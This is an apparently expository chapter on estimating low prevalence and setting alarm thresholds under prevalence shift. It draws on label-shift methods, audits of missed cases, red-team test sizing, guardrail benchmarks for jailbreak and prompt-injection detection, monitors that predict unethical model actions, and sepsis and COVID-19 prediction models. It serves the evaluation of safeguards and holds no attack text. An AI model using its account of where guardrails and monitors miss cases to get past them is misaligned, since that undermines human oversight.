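Distinguishing a prevalence of 1 in 100,000 from zero calls for a standard error of no more than half that prevalence. Reaching that precision with the estimator takes 3.3 billion labelled harmless cases, even with unlimited data on alarms. With a million such cases, the standard error is about 1 in 3,500, or 29 times the prevalence, and the estimate would be negative almost half the time. Counting true cases directly in a random sample would give the required precision with about 400,000 labelled cases, so anyone able to label billions would not need the estimator.

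### Black-box shift estimation

Machine-learning researchers use the same equation to correct a detector after a prevalence shift. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a model that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. In its training data, 0.1% of patients had pneumonia. In January it suddenly predicts pneumonia for 5%, and the clinic wants to know the real rate before anyone has checked the new patients. Their method has four steps:

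1. Run the detector on labelled cases that it was not trained on, and record how often each true class receives each prediction. This table is the confusion matrix.
2. Run it on the new, unlabelled cases and record the share that receives each prediction.
3. Solve the linear equations that connect the two, which gives the ratio of each class's new prevalence to its old one.
4. Retrain the detector with each class weighted by its ratio.

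With two classes, step 3 is the Rogan-Gladen calculation. The method works even if the detector is biased or badly calibrated, as long as its predictions differ between the classes and the labelled data include every class. It also assumes that only the prevalence changes, so pneumonia must look the same on an X-ray in January as it did in August.

Lipton and colleagues note that the estimated weights for rare classes can be negative, and their algorithm replaces these with zero. This keeps the retraining stable, but in a screening system a weight of zero would mean retraining the detector without the cases it is meant to catch.

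The method is better at revealing a large jump. If the prevalence in the running example rose from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the system would raise about 860 more alarms a day, which is over three times the standard deviation. An operator could notice that within a day or two if the harmless traffic had not also changed.

### Expectation-maximisation

A single threshold discards information, since a score of 5 counts for no more than a score of 1.6. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, use the detector's full probability estimates instead. Their procedure is a form of expectation-maximisation, a standard way of fitting a model when some of the data, here the true classes, are hidden:

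1. Take the prevalence in the training data as the first guess.
2. Adjust every new case's probability to the current guess with Bayes' rule, as in Elkan's correction.
3. Average the adjusted probabilities over all the new cases. The average is the next guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

No round lowers the probability of the new data under the model. Both this procedure and black-box shift estimation assume that the cases within each class look the same as in training, but only this procedure also needs reasonably accurate probabilities.

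Saerens and colleagues trained a neural network on artificial data with two equally common classes and tested it on sets of 1,000 cases. When the true share of one class was 10%, expectation-maximisation estimated 14.7% on average, and the confusion-matrix method estimated 18.1%. At 50%, both were within one point of the truth. The estimates were biased towards the training share of 50%, and the errors grew as the true share moved away from it. The lowest prevalence they tested was still 10,000 times that of the running example.

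In theory, using the full scores helps a lot. If the operator knew both bell curves exactly, the most probable prevalence given all the scores would have the required precision after about 17 million unlabelled cases, or 17 days of traffic. Nearly all of the information comes from scores between 4 and 6, where true cases start to be about as common as harmless ones. But if one harmless case in 100,000 scored like a true case, the estimate would double to 2 in 100,000, and no amount of unlabelled data would reveal the error. The operator would need about 300,000 labelled harmless cases to have a 95% chance of finding even one that scores this way.

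The stopping rule can also cause errors. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, stop when no class's estimated share changes by more than one in a million. That is strict enough for their data because every class is fairly common. In the running example, the same rule would stop the procedure at about 3 in 100,000, three times the true prevalence, because the estimate changes very little in the last rounds.

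Later methods, such as the one in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), still rely on the main assumption that the distribution of features within each class stays the same. Even when this assumption holds, low prevalence makes learning slower. Jiao, Zhang and Nowak (2011), in *Minimax-Optimal Bounds for Detectors Based on Estimated Prior Probabilities*, studied detectors that use an estimated prevalence as if it were the true one. Under typical conditions, the extra errors this causes shrink in inverse proportion to the number of training cases, but the guarantee weakens as the prevalence approaches zero.

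Whichever method an operator uses, the published interval should include the uncertainty in the detector. An ordinary binomial interval leaves this out, as Evans, Weinberg and colleagues (2021) point out in *Inference with generalizable classifier predictions*. To include it, they repeatedly resample both the labelled and the new data, retrain the classifier each time, and measure how much the estimated prevalence varies.

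### What a few labels add

Two tests from October 2026 compared corrections made with and without labels. Iqbal and colleagues simulated prevalence shifts by resampling five public data sets. The systems they tested included Jev, a commercial model that gives probabilities for a list of options. On hate speech, Jev's average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.271 after the shift. Expectation-maximisation without labels reduced this only to 0.254. Recalibrating Jev on about 1,900 labelled examples from before the shift, then applying expectation-maximisation, reduced it to 0.071. Most of the original error was therefore poor calibration, which adjusting the prevalence could not fix.

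*Fear Is Not Always Fear* (Öhman and Koufakou, 2026) tested classifiers that detect emotions in text on data sets other than the ones used to train them. It measured how much the squared error of their probabilities exceeded that of a classifier trained on the target data. Label-free expectation-maximisation raised this excess from 0.112 to 0.122, whereas correcting with known prevalences lowered it to 0.055 and shifting the probabilities to fit labelled examples lowered it to 0.031. The data sets differed in which texts they labelled as surprise, for example, so the content of a class could change as well as its frequency. Expectation-maximisation assumes that only the frequency changes.

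About 50 labels were enough for one of Öhman and Koufakou's data sets, but small samples of rare emotions often contained no positive examples. The problem is far worse in the running example, where only about one in 2,000 samples of 50 labels would contain a true case. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) describes a correction that shifts the log-odds of every case by the same amount, until the average probability matches the share of true cases in a labelled pilot sample. If the pilot sample contained no true cases, the correction would push every probability to zero. The correction is also retrospective, because medical outcomes such as a patient's condition after two years take time to observe.

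### Misses that nobody investigates

Most operators get their labels by investigating alarms, which can work well for counting true cases if they choose the alarms carefully. In the running example, a threshold of 4 produces about 33 alarms a day, few enough to check every one, and between one and two of them are true. After two months, investigators would have confirmed about 95 true cases. Dividing that count by the detection rate of 15.9% would give the prevalence to within about 20%, without knowing the false-alarm rate.

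The detection rate is the weak point of the prevalence estimate because it cannot be measured from investigated alarms alone. If only alarms are investigated, every true case on file is one that the detector caught, so the detection rate calculated from the records is 100%, an error called verification bias. If the mean score of true cases were actually 2.5 instead of the assumed 3, only 6.7% of them would reach the threshold of 4, and the estimated prevalence would be 58% too low.

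New kinds of true case are even easier to overlook. Suppose there are usually ten true cases a day, and then ten more start to arrive each day, disguised so that they score like harmless cases. The prevalence would double, but at a threshold of 1.5 the number of confirmed true cases would rise only from 9.3 to 10.0 a day.

An operator can find such misses by auditing a random sample of the cases that did not set off an alarm. With the threshold at 1.5, the sample must be this large to have a 95% chance of containing at least one miss:

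| Prevalence | Unflagged cases per miss | Audits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 14,000 | 42,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.4 million | 4.2 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 140 million | 420 million |

At five minutes per case, the audit in the first row would take about 440 eight-hour workdays and the one in the second row about 44,000. Auditing can therefore test whether prevalence is high, but measuring a low prevalence would take too much work. Reviewers would also have to be extremely accurate. At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, reviewers who mistook one harmless case in 100,000 for a true one would report 14 false misses for every real one. A second reviewer should therefore check each apparent miss.

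Auditing more of the cases just below the threshold reduces the number of audits needed to find a miss. Cases scoring between 1 and 1.5 make up 10% of unflagged cases but 66% of the misses, so about 625,000 audits in that range would have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. The estimate will be too high unless the operator records each case's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. Some audits should still cover the lowest scores, because disguised cases can turn up there.

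Epidemiologists face a similar choice between convenient samples and random ones. *From case counts to probability sampling* simulates a year of pandemic surveillance 1,000 times, with non-random test results every week and random samples in selected weeks. An operator could combine alarm investigations and audits in the same way. But the simulation assumes unlimited resources, and when cases are rare, the cost of random sampling is the main obstacle.

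### What red-team tests can prove

Testers can create their own cases instead of waiting for true ones. Red-teamers try to get harmful outputs from an AI model and report how often they succeed. Even a perfect result leaves the prevalence unknown, but it can provide the other number the calculation needs, the share of attacks that would get through.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, worked out how much a test with no harmful outputs should change anyone's mind. The paper compares two hypotheses: a model with an elevated harm rate p, and one with an acceptable rate of half that. A clean run of n independent prompts multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by

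[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n

Suppose that deploying an unsafe model costs L times as much as an unnecessary delay, and that the odds of elevated risk before the test are O. Deployment is then justified when the odds after the test are at most 1/L, so the clean run must multiply them by no more than

τ = 1/(L × O)

This is the expected-cost rule again, applied to one deployment decision instead of a stream of cases. A regulator who considers an unsafe deployment 100 times as costly as a delay, and starts with even odds, needs a τ of 0.01, a hundredfold fall in the odds. Kaur calculates the number of prompts for this and for weaker standards:

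| What a clean run must achieve | Harm rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of elevated risk | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Let a model with this harm rate pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed had 2,100 prompts. That is enough to meet every standard at a harm rate of 1 in 100, but none at 1 in 10,000. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, can show at best that the harm rate is below about 1 in 174.

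How bad a mistake would be affects these numbers much less than the harm rate does. If L were 100,000, the cost ratio in the running example, the last row would rise to about 2,300, 23,000 and 230,000 prompts. Raising the stakes a thousandfold makes the required test 2.5 times as large, while a tenfold fall in the harm rate makes it ten times as large. Testers who disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be can therefore still roughly agree on the size of a test if they agree on the harm rate it has to detect.

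All of these figures hold only if the prompts are independent. If prompts come in families of ten paraphrases, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same family, Kaur's approximate correction divides the number of prompts by 1.9, so AdvBench's 520 would count as about 270 independent prompts.

Skilled attackers can provide stronger evidence with far fewer trials. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, percentages that are illustrative, not measured. One failed campaign would cut the odds that a model is unsafe ninefold. Getting the same reduction from fixed prompts would take about 4,400 of them at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. Testers need to know both success rates, because if the campaign also succeeded against 90% of safe models, its failure would provide no evidence. A campaign also counts as one trial however many prompts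 it uses, because each attempt builds on the last.

As with synthetic true cases, these results apply to real use only if the test attacks resemble real ones. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Most of those queries were ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

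## When true cases become more common and nothing else changes

Even a good estimate of prevalence describes only the period its data came from. In a prevalence shift, the share of true cases changes but the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, write this as P(X | Y) staying the same while P(Y) changes, where Y is a case's true class and X is everything the detector can observe about it. This assumption is natural when the condition causes the evidence, as a disease causes symptoms.

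The assumption that nothing else changes fails when the evidence helps to cause the outcome. High blood pressure helps to cause heart attacks, so heart attacks become more common as a population's blood pressure rises, while the risk at any given blood pressure stays the same. Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026) call this kind of change covariate shift in *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*. The features change, but the way the outcome depends on them does not. Correct probabilities therefore remain correct, and an operator who adjusted them for the higher prevalence would count the increase twice. Langseth and colleagues add that populations split by age, region or hospital generally differ in more than one way. Real crises change the nature of the cases as well as their number, but a pure prevalence shift shows how much damage a change in their number can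 cause by itself.

### A hundredfold rise

In the running example, the operator has set the threshold at 1.5, the best choice at a prevalence of 1 in 100,000. A crisis then makes true cases a hundred times as common, and nobody changes the threshold:

| With the threshold at 1.5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| False-alarm rate | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.98 | 0.98 |
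| Alarms a day | 66,800 | 67,700 |
| Precision | 0.014% | 1.4% |
| Misses a day | 0.67 | 67 |
| Chance that a case scoring 3 is true | 0.09% | 8.3% |
| Daily loss | 134,000 | 6,750,000 |
| Best threshold | 1.50 | −0.04 |
| Daily loss at the best threshold | 134,000 | 634,000 |

The top three rows stay the same because they describe the scores within each class. The daily loss rises fiftyfold, to more than ten times the loss at the best threshold. Accuracy, the share of cases that the system classifies correctly, stays at 93.3% because both error rates happen to be equal at this threshold.

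When true cases become more common, the alarms become more precise even though the threshold is now less suitable. The review team used to find about nine true cases a day, one in every 7,200 alarms. It now finds 933, roughly one in every 70, with hardly any more alarms to check. A manager who judges the system by its precision would think it was working better than ever, because the team's records don't include the 67 true cases missed each day. The right response is to lower the threshold to −0.04, which cuts the misses to 1.2 a day. But this looks like a step backwards, because it raises false alarms to 514,000 a day and reduces precision to 0.19%.

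If precision rises while the threshold and error rates stay the same, true cases must have become more common. Cases just below the threshold are then also more likely to be true cases, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

Elkan's correction is simpler in odds, the form that Flores and colleagues use. Each case's odds rise by the same factor as the prevalence odds, about 100 in this crisis. A case that scores −0.04 is now as likely to be true as one that scored 1.5 before the crisis, about 1 in 100,000. The cost ratio sets the cut-off at that probability, so the crisis does not change the cut-off. An operator whose detector gives probabilities can therefore correct them and keep the cut-off, but one whose detector gives raw scores has to lower the threshold. Doing both would correct for the change twice, which would lower the threshold to about −1.57 and flag 94% of harmless cases.

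A rough estimate of the new prevalence can be enough to avoid most of the added loss. If the operator notices the rise but estimates the prevalence at 1 in 10,000, ten times too low, the threshold drops to 0.73 and the daily loss to 1.4 million, which removes 87% of the avoidable loss.

To prepare for an increase in true cases, an operator needs to test the detector at scores that normally never set off an alarm. Flores and colleagues point out that if the operator can bound the prevalence, the detector's probabilities need to be right only over the corresponding range. Here, that range covers scores between −0.04 and 1.5, which include 45% of harmless cases but only 6.6% of true ones. Evidence about true cases in that range will be scarce, and an operator who checks only how well the detector recognises obvious cases will collect none.

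### When the crisis passes

Suppose the prevalence goes back to 1 in 100,000 and the threshold stays at −0.04. The system raises about 514,000 false alarms a day instead of 66,800. At five minutes each, they would occupy about 5,350 people instead of 700. The extra alarms prevent two misses every three days. The daily loss is 515,000 units, nearly four times the minimum.

Keeping the crisis threshold after the crisis ends wastes 382,000 units a day, while keeping the old threshold during the crisis wastes 6.1 million, about 16 times as much. An operator who had to choose one of these two thresholds permanently would do better with the lower crisis threshold if more than about one day in 17 was a crisis day.

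However, this kind of waste can last a long time. With the threshold at −0.04, the system misses a true case about once every 83 days. Whoever raises it back to 1.5 will soon have to explain a missed case, even though raising it was right at this cost ratio. Prevalence can also fall because the screening works. Balayla (2020), in *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves*, calls this the screening paradox. A test that leads to early treatment makes the disease rarer, which makes the test's positive results less reliable. The lower precision would be a good reason to raise the threshold, but it would not mean that the detector had become worse.

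### How a test set's prevalence gets into the threshold

A shift can also happen on the day a system goes live, because developers rarely tune a detector on data with the same share of true cases as real traffic. How much this matters depends on what they tune for. One popular measure is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate:

F1 = 2 × true alarms / (2 × true alarms + false alarms + misses)

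The table shows the threshold that each method would choose for the running example, given unlimited test data with three different shares of true cases:

| What the developers tune for | Half of test cases true | 1 in 100 true | 1 in 100,000 true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 1.50 | 3.03 | 5.34 |
| Highest F1 | 1.46 | 2.77 | 4.36 |
| Lowest expected cost at the test set's prevalence | −2.34 | −0.81 | 1.50 |
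| Lowest expected cost at 1 in 100,000 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| False-alarm rate of 1% | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Miss rate of 1% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The first three methods set the threshold as if true cases were as common in deployment as in the test set. Maximising accuracy on the balanced set gives the right threshold only by coincidence, because a cost ratio of 100,000 exactly offsets a prevalence of 1 in 100,000. Even on a test set that matches real traffic, the F1-best threshold of 4.36 misses 91% of true cases, because F1 gives a miss the same weight as a false alarm. Minimising expected cost on a balanced set without correcting the prevalence makes the opposite error and flags 99% of harmless cases.

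In the fourth method, Flores and colleagues reweight the test cases, so developers don't need a test set with a realistic mix. If π₀ is the prevalence in the test set and π the prevalence in use, each true case gets a weight of π/π₀ and each harmless case a weight of (1 − π)/(1 − π₀). On the balanced set, a true case then counts as 0.00002 of a case and a harmless one as about 2. Multiplying the weight of a true case by the cost ratio makes a miss count as about 2 as well, so the best threshold, 1.5, is the one that gives the fewest errors in total. When the prevalence is uncertain, they propose averaging the cost over a range of plausible prevalences.

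The last two methods avoid the problem because neither error rate depends on prevalence. But a false-alarm rate of 1%, like a cap on misses, minimises expected cost at only one prevalence, about 1 in 1.2 million in the running example.

### An experiment on thirty medical image tasks

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured what happens when developers ignore such a shift. They collected 30 public image classification tasks, including X-rays, brain scans, microscope images and pictures from inside the gut, and trained a neural network on each. They kept a tenth of each data set as a test set, with equal numbers in every class, to represent the developers' own data. They drew samples from another 30% to represent a hospital that uses the system. In these samples, the most common class was 1 to 10 times as frequent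 as the rarest. Resampling changes how often each class occurs but not what its images look like, so the experiment is close to a pure prevalence shift.

Their first experiment compared ways of correcting the probabilities. Calibration error generally grew as the class frequencies moved away from those in development. Temperature scaling, the usual remedy, did not fix this. It divides all of a network's raw outputs by one number, which can make the network less confident but can't make one class more probable relative to another. The method that worked also adds a constant for each class, fitted on the development data with each class weighted by its new frequency divided by its old one. It kept the calibration error close to zero at every imbalance they tried, without any labelled images from the new hospital.

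The second experiment examined decisions on the 24 two-class tasks. A cut-off tuned on the developers' balanced test set did not carry over to the shifted samples. Correcting the probabilities and then choosing the more probable class gave the best accuracy whatever the shift, and it reduced expected cost by an average of 25% compared with the uncorrected network.

The third was about whether scores from development predict performance in use. At the largest imbalance, with uncorrected networks, accuracy differed from its development value by up to 0.18, F1 by up to 0.46, and the Matthews correlation coefficient (the correlation between predictions and true classes) by up to 0.32. After correction, the largest gap for accuracy grew to 0.41. This is not a fault in the correction, because a classifier that has learned nothing scores 50% on two balanced classes and 91% when one class is ten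 times as common and it always names that class, a difference of 0.41. Expected cost calculated with the new frequencies gave reliable estimates throughout.

Godau and colleagues also checked 53 publications that used the same data. Only one mentioned recalibration, and about three quarters did not report how they turned scores into decisions.

The experiment supports the theory, but under mild conditions. The rarer of two classes never made up less than 9% of cases, and both kinds of error counted equally. The corrections used the true class frequencies or slightly altered versions of them, with a floor of 1% per class before rescaling. That floor is a thousand times the everyday prevalence in the running example. The 25% improvement is also weak evidence about rare catastrophes, where the shift can be far larger and one kind of error far worse than the other.

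### Guardrails tuned on benchmarks

Benchmarks for AI guardrails contain very different shares of harmful prompts. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tests filters for jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around a model's safety training, and sets the threshold for each data set to maximise F1. One of its test sets is 97% malicious, so blocking every prompt would give an F1 of 0.985, slightly above the 0.981 achieved by the best filter trained for that test. The paper notes that F1 is not enough here, because the filter, unlike blocking everything, does distinguish malicious prompts from benign ones. If half the prompts were malicious, blocking everything would score only 0.67.

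The best threshold can depend on the measure used to choose it, even when the prompts stay the same. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) used Jev, a commercial model that gives probabilities, to screen 970 prompts, 720 of them harmful. The best threshold was 0.60 for F1 on harmful prompts. It was 0.74 for the average of the F1 scores on harmful and safe prompts, measured on the whole system, including the language model's own refusals. At the default threshold of 0.5, Jev blocked 698 harmful prompts and 24 safe ones, a precision of 97%. If only 8% of prompts were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be 47%. Precision in real use might be higher, because the safe prompts in this benchmark are designed to resemble harmful ones.

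The threshold's effect also depended on the type of harmful prompt. AdvBench's blunt requests had an average score of 0.98, so almost any threshold stopped them. The harmful prompts in XSTest, a benchmark that pairs dangerous questions with harmless ones that look similar, averaged 0.87, and far more of them got through as the threshold rose. Someone who tuned the threshold on AdvBench alone would therefore think its value hardly mattered.

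A default threshold of 0.5 is often a poor choice, even for the benchmark being tested. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) varied the threshold of three guard models on prompts and answers from Southeast Asia. For the two models trained specifically as guards, F1 peaked at a threshold of around 0.1. If a detector's probabilities are correct, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the highest F1 it can reach, so a good detector's F1 should peak at a threshold a little below 0.5. A peak near 0.1 suggests that these guards assign probabilities that are too low to harmful content.

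A threshold may not even transfer between training runs of the same detector. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained neural networks to detect prompt injection, text that tries to override a system's instructions. They trained each network five times with different random seeds, each time picking the threshold with the best F1 on a validation set in which 51% of cases were attacks. For one network, the five thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. F1 was almost flat over that range, so performance on the benchmark barely differed. That network had an F1 above 0.98, but its precision would be 89% if one prompt in ten were an attack and 7% if one in a thousand were.

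A guardrail's behavior can also depend on how common unsafe content was in its training data. *TWGuard* (2026) compares two versions of a guard model for Taiwan, one trained on data with the natural 7.2% share of unsafe content and the other on balanced classes. The version trained on the natural mix raised fewer false alarms and caught slightly fewer unsafe cases, as one would expect when unsafe content is rare in training. Its precision was also higher at most detection rates, so a shift in the threshold can't fully explain the difference.

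Some evaluations now recalculate precision for a realistic prevalence. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests monitors that try to predict a model's unethical actions, assumes that 8% of cases are unethical, based on the share of malicious queries in real chatbot use. It counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25% of unethical cases and has a precision of at least 70%. Assuming a realistic prevalence is better than using the benchmark's own mix, but the standard still depends on the 8% figure. A monitor that exactly met both limits would have a false-alarm rate of about 2.8%, and its precision at a prevalence of 1 in 100,000 would be 0.027%.

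Developers who don't want to assume any prevalence can fix the false-alarm rate instead, but the harmless cases they use to set it must resemble those in real use. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, studied jailbreak detectors that read a language model's internal signals. They set one detector's threshold to flag 5% of curated harmless prompts. On harmless prompts from real users, it flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. Every prompt in the comparison was harmless, so the prevalence of attacks did not affect these rates. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) reports a similar spread for models that judge images and text, with thresholds set for 5% false alarms in training giving between 2.6% and 27.0% on another benchmark.

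In Tehabsim and colleagues' study, resetting the detector's threshold using real users' prompts brought the share of harmless prompts it flagged back to between 3.2% and 5.4%. On one language model, this also cut the average detection rate across 12 kinds of attack from 96.5% to 57%. The earlier detection rate had depended on flagging far more harmless prompts than intended.

### Balayla's prevalence threshold

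The term "prevalence threshold" sounds like an answer to the problem of this section, but it refers to something else. Balayla plots a test's precision against the prevalence, with both error rates fixed. For a good test, the curve rises steeply from zero and then levels off. The prevalence threshold is the prevalence at which the curve bends most sharply. If d is the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the formula simplifies to

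prevalence threshold = √f / (√d + √f)

At the prevalence threshold, the slope of the curve is exactly 1, so precision falls by one percentage point for each percentage point that prevalence falls. Below the threshold, precision falls faster. Balayla's example is a COVID-19 swab test with a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, which has a prevalence threshold of 9.3%. Precision is still about 91% at that threshold, but it drops to 49% at a prevalence of 1%. Doctors can use the formula to see quickly when a positive result needs confirming.

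An operator cannot use the prevalence threshold to decide where to set an alarm, because it takes the error rates as given and leaves out the cost of each error. In the running example, an alarm threshold of 1.5 has a prevalence threshold of 21%, far above the prevalence in both everyday and crisis periods. An operator who distrusted alarms for that reason would ignore them in both periods, even though the detector is well worth using in both at this cost ratio.

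To keep precision on the flat part of the curve, the operator could raise the alarm threshold until the prevalence threshold fell to 1 in 100,000. The alarm threshold would then be about 9, and the system would catch roughly one true case in a billion. Nearly every alarm would be real, but with ten true cases a day, the first alarm would take hundreds of thousands of years to arrive.

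## When a crisis changes the cases as well as their number

When a pandemic, a war or a wave of cyberattacks makes true cases more common, other things usually change too. The true cases may look different, sometimes because attackers have adapted to the screening. Harmless cases that resemble them may become more common. The harm from each error may also change, because staff are overstretched or because blocking an innocent request does more damage in an emergency.

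Some of these changes can raise the best threshold, and others can lower it. The table starts from the crisis in the running example, in which 1 case in 1,000 is true, and adds other changes. Disguised true cases have a mean score of 2 instead of 3. Lookalikes make up a tenth of harmless cases and also have a mean score of 2. Where false alarms are more harmful, they do ten times as much harm as before, which cuts the cost ratio to 10,000.

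| What the crisis changes | Misses a day at 1.5 | False alarms a day at 1.5 | Best threshold | False-alarm rate at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence only | 67 | 66,700 | −0.04 | 51% |
| Prevalence, and true cases are disguised | 309 | 66,700 | −1.30 | 90% |
| Prevalence, and lookalikes multiply | 67 | 129,000 | −0.07 | 57% |
| Prevalence, and false alarms cost more | 67 | 66,700 | 0.73 | 23% |
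| All of these | 309 | 129,000 | −0.20 | 62% |

An operator who allowed only for the new prevalence would set the threshold at −0.04. If the true cases were also disguised, that choice would still cut the daily loss from 30.9 million units to 2.6 million. The lowest achievable loss would be 951,000, only slightly below the 999,000 from flagging everything, so the detector would be almost useless. If each false alarm instead caused a hundred times as much loss, the best threshold would stay at 1.5, the same as without a crisis.

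The number of alarms isn't enough to tell which of these changes has happened. If the lookalikes appear but the prevalence stays at 1 in 100,000, alarms rise from 66,800 to about 129,000 a day. The Rogan-Gladen estimator, which still uses the old false-alarm rate, then gives a prevalence of 7.2%, about 7,200 times too high. An operator who set the threshold for that prevalence would flag 94% of harmless cases.

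### Sepsis alerts in the first weeks of COVID-19

Hospitals faced a problem like this in the spring of 2020. Many in the US use the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case. They used the same threshold throughout, a score of 6 on a scale of 0 to 100, and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

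| Week | Patients in the 24 hospitals | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Daily alerts rose by 43% even though the number of patients fell by 35%.

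The share rose partly because hospitals cancelled planned operations, so the patients who remained were sicker on average. But even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from new patients or from a change in the condition of those already there.

The study did not measure the model's accuracy, so it cannot show how many of these alerts were false. Many may have been justified, since more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave needed intensive care or died. Others may have come from conditions that resemble sepsis. DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* attributes the problem at the University of Michigan to a change in the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, since a fever could now easily mean COVID-19. Even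 a correct alert might not have helped much because, as Wong and colleagues point out, hospitals had designed many of their sepsis responses for bacterial infections.

The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived. According to the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, nurses had reported more alerts than they could handle. Karandeep Singh, who headed the committee that oversees the hospital's clinical AI, said that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only a limited number of alerts.

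During a shortage of nurses, each false alarm does more harm, because the time it takes has to come from other seriously ill patients. In the running example, at the everyday prevalence, the alarms at a threshold of 1.5 would stop being worthwhile once a false alarm did about 14 times as much harm as before. Even then, raising the threshold to about 2.4 would be better than switching the alarms off, and would prevent around 60% of the loss the operator would suffer with no detector.

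Michigan may have lost little by switching the alerts off, though a hospital with a better detector would lose more. DHInsights describes an earlier evaluation there in which the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases in 2018 and 2019 and rarely found one that staff had not already noticed. At two county emergency departments in 2023, with the same threshold of 6, it caught only 14.7% of cases within a six-hour window, with a precision of 7.6%, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*.

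Epic has since released a more accurate version, but its thresholds still do not carry over from one hospital to another. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own past patients. The threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 across the systems. A threshold of 25 would miss more than 40% of cases in one system and fewer than 40% in the others. This gap arose between health systems in calm conditions, so a sudden change in one hospital's patients could plausibly create a similar one.

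### A steady ranking with unsteady error rates

A study of another COVID-19 detector did measure accuracy, over a much longer period. Kaiser Permanente Washington, a health system with more than 400,000 patients, wanted to identify the infected people who most needed the antiviral drug Paxlovid. In *Development and Validation of an Electronic Health Record-Derived Prediction Model*, Coley, Hays and colleagues (2025) used 67,530 infections to build a model that predicts whether an infected adult will be hospitalized or die within 14 days. These outcomes followed 42.7 of every 1,000 recorded infections in 2020, 38.0 in 2021 and 8.7 in 2022.

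To imitate real use, the researchers trained the model on all infections up to a certain date and set the threshold to flag the 10% with the highest risk scores. They then tested it on the next two months, added those months to the training data and repeated the process. The model's ability to rank patients by risk held up fairly well throughout. At the threshold, however, the detection rate ranged from below 30% to above 50%, and precision was between 15% and 22% from October 2020 to mid-2021 but stayed below 7% in the last six months.

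The fall in events can explain most of the loss of precision. If both error rates had stayed the same, a drop from about 40 to 8.7 events per 1,000 infections would have cut precision from 15–22% to roughly 4–6%. A change in prevalence alone cannot explain the changes in the detection rate. These swings occurred even though the researchers reset the threshold every two months.

With each wave of vaccination, more of the infected people had some protection, so fewer of them reached the threshold. In the final year, the share flagged stayed well below the intended 10%. Home tests also brought milder infections into the records. Of every 1,000 infections first documented by a home test, 1.6 led to hospitalization or death, compared with 23.4 for those documented by a laboratory PCR test. The researchers also left out patients who had received antiviral drugs. Once Paxlovid became available,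 this probably removed some of the people at highest risk, who would have been easiest for the model to flag.

The same contrast appeared in models that predict deaths after surgery. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* found that, for one type of model, the area under the ROC curve hardly changed while the trade-off between precision and detection rate became much worse. These results came from one hospital, with few patients in the first wave. Still, someone who monitored only the area under the curve would have noticed almost no change in either case.

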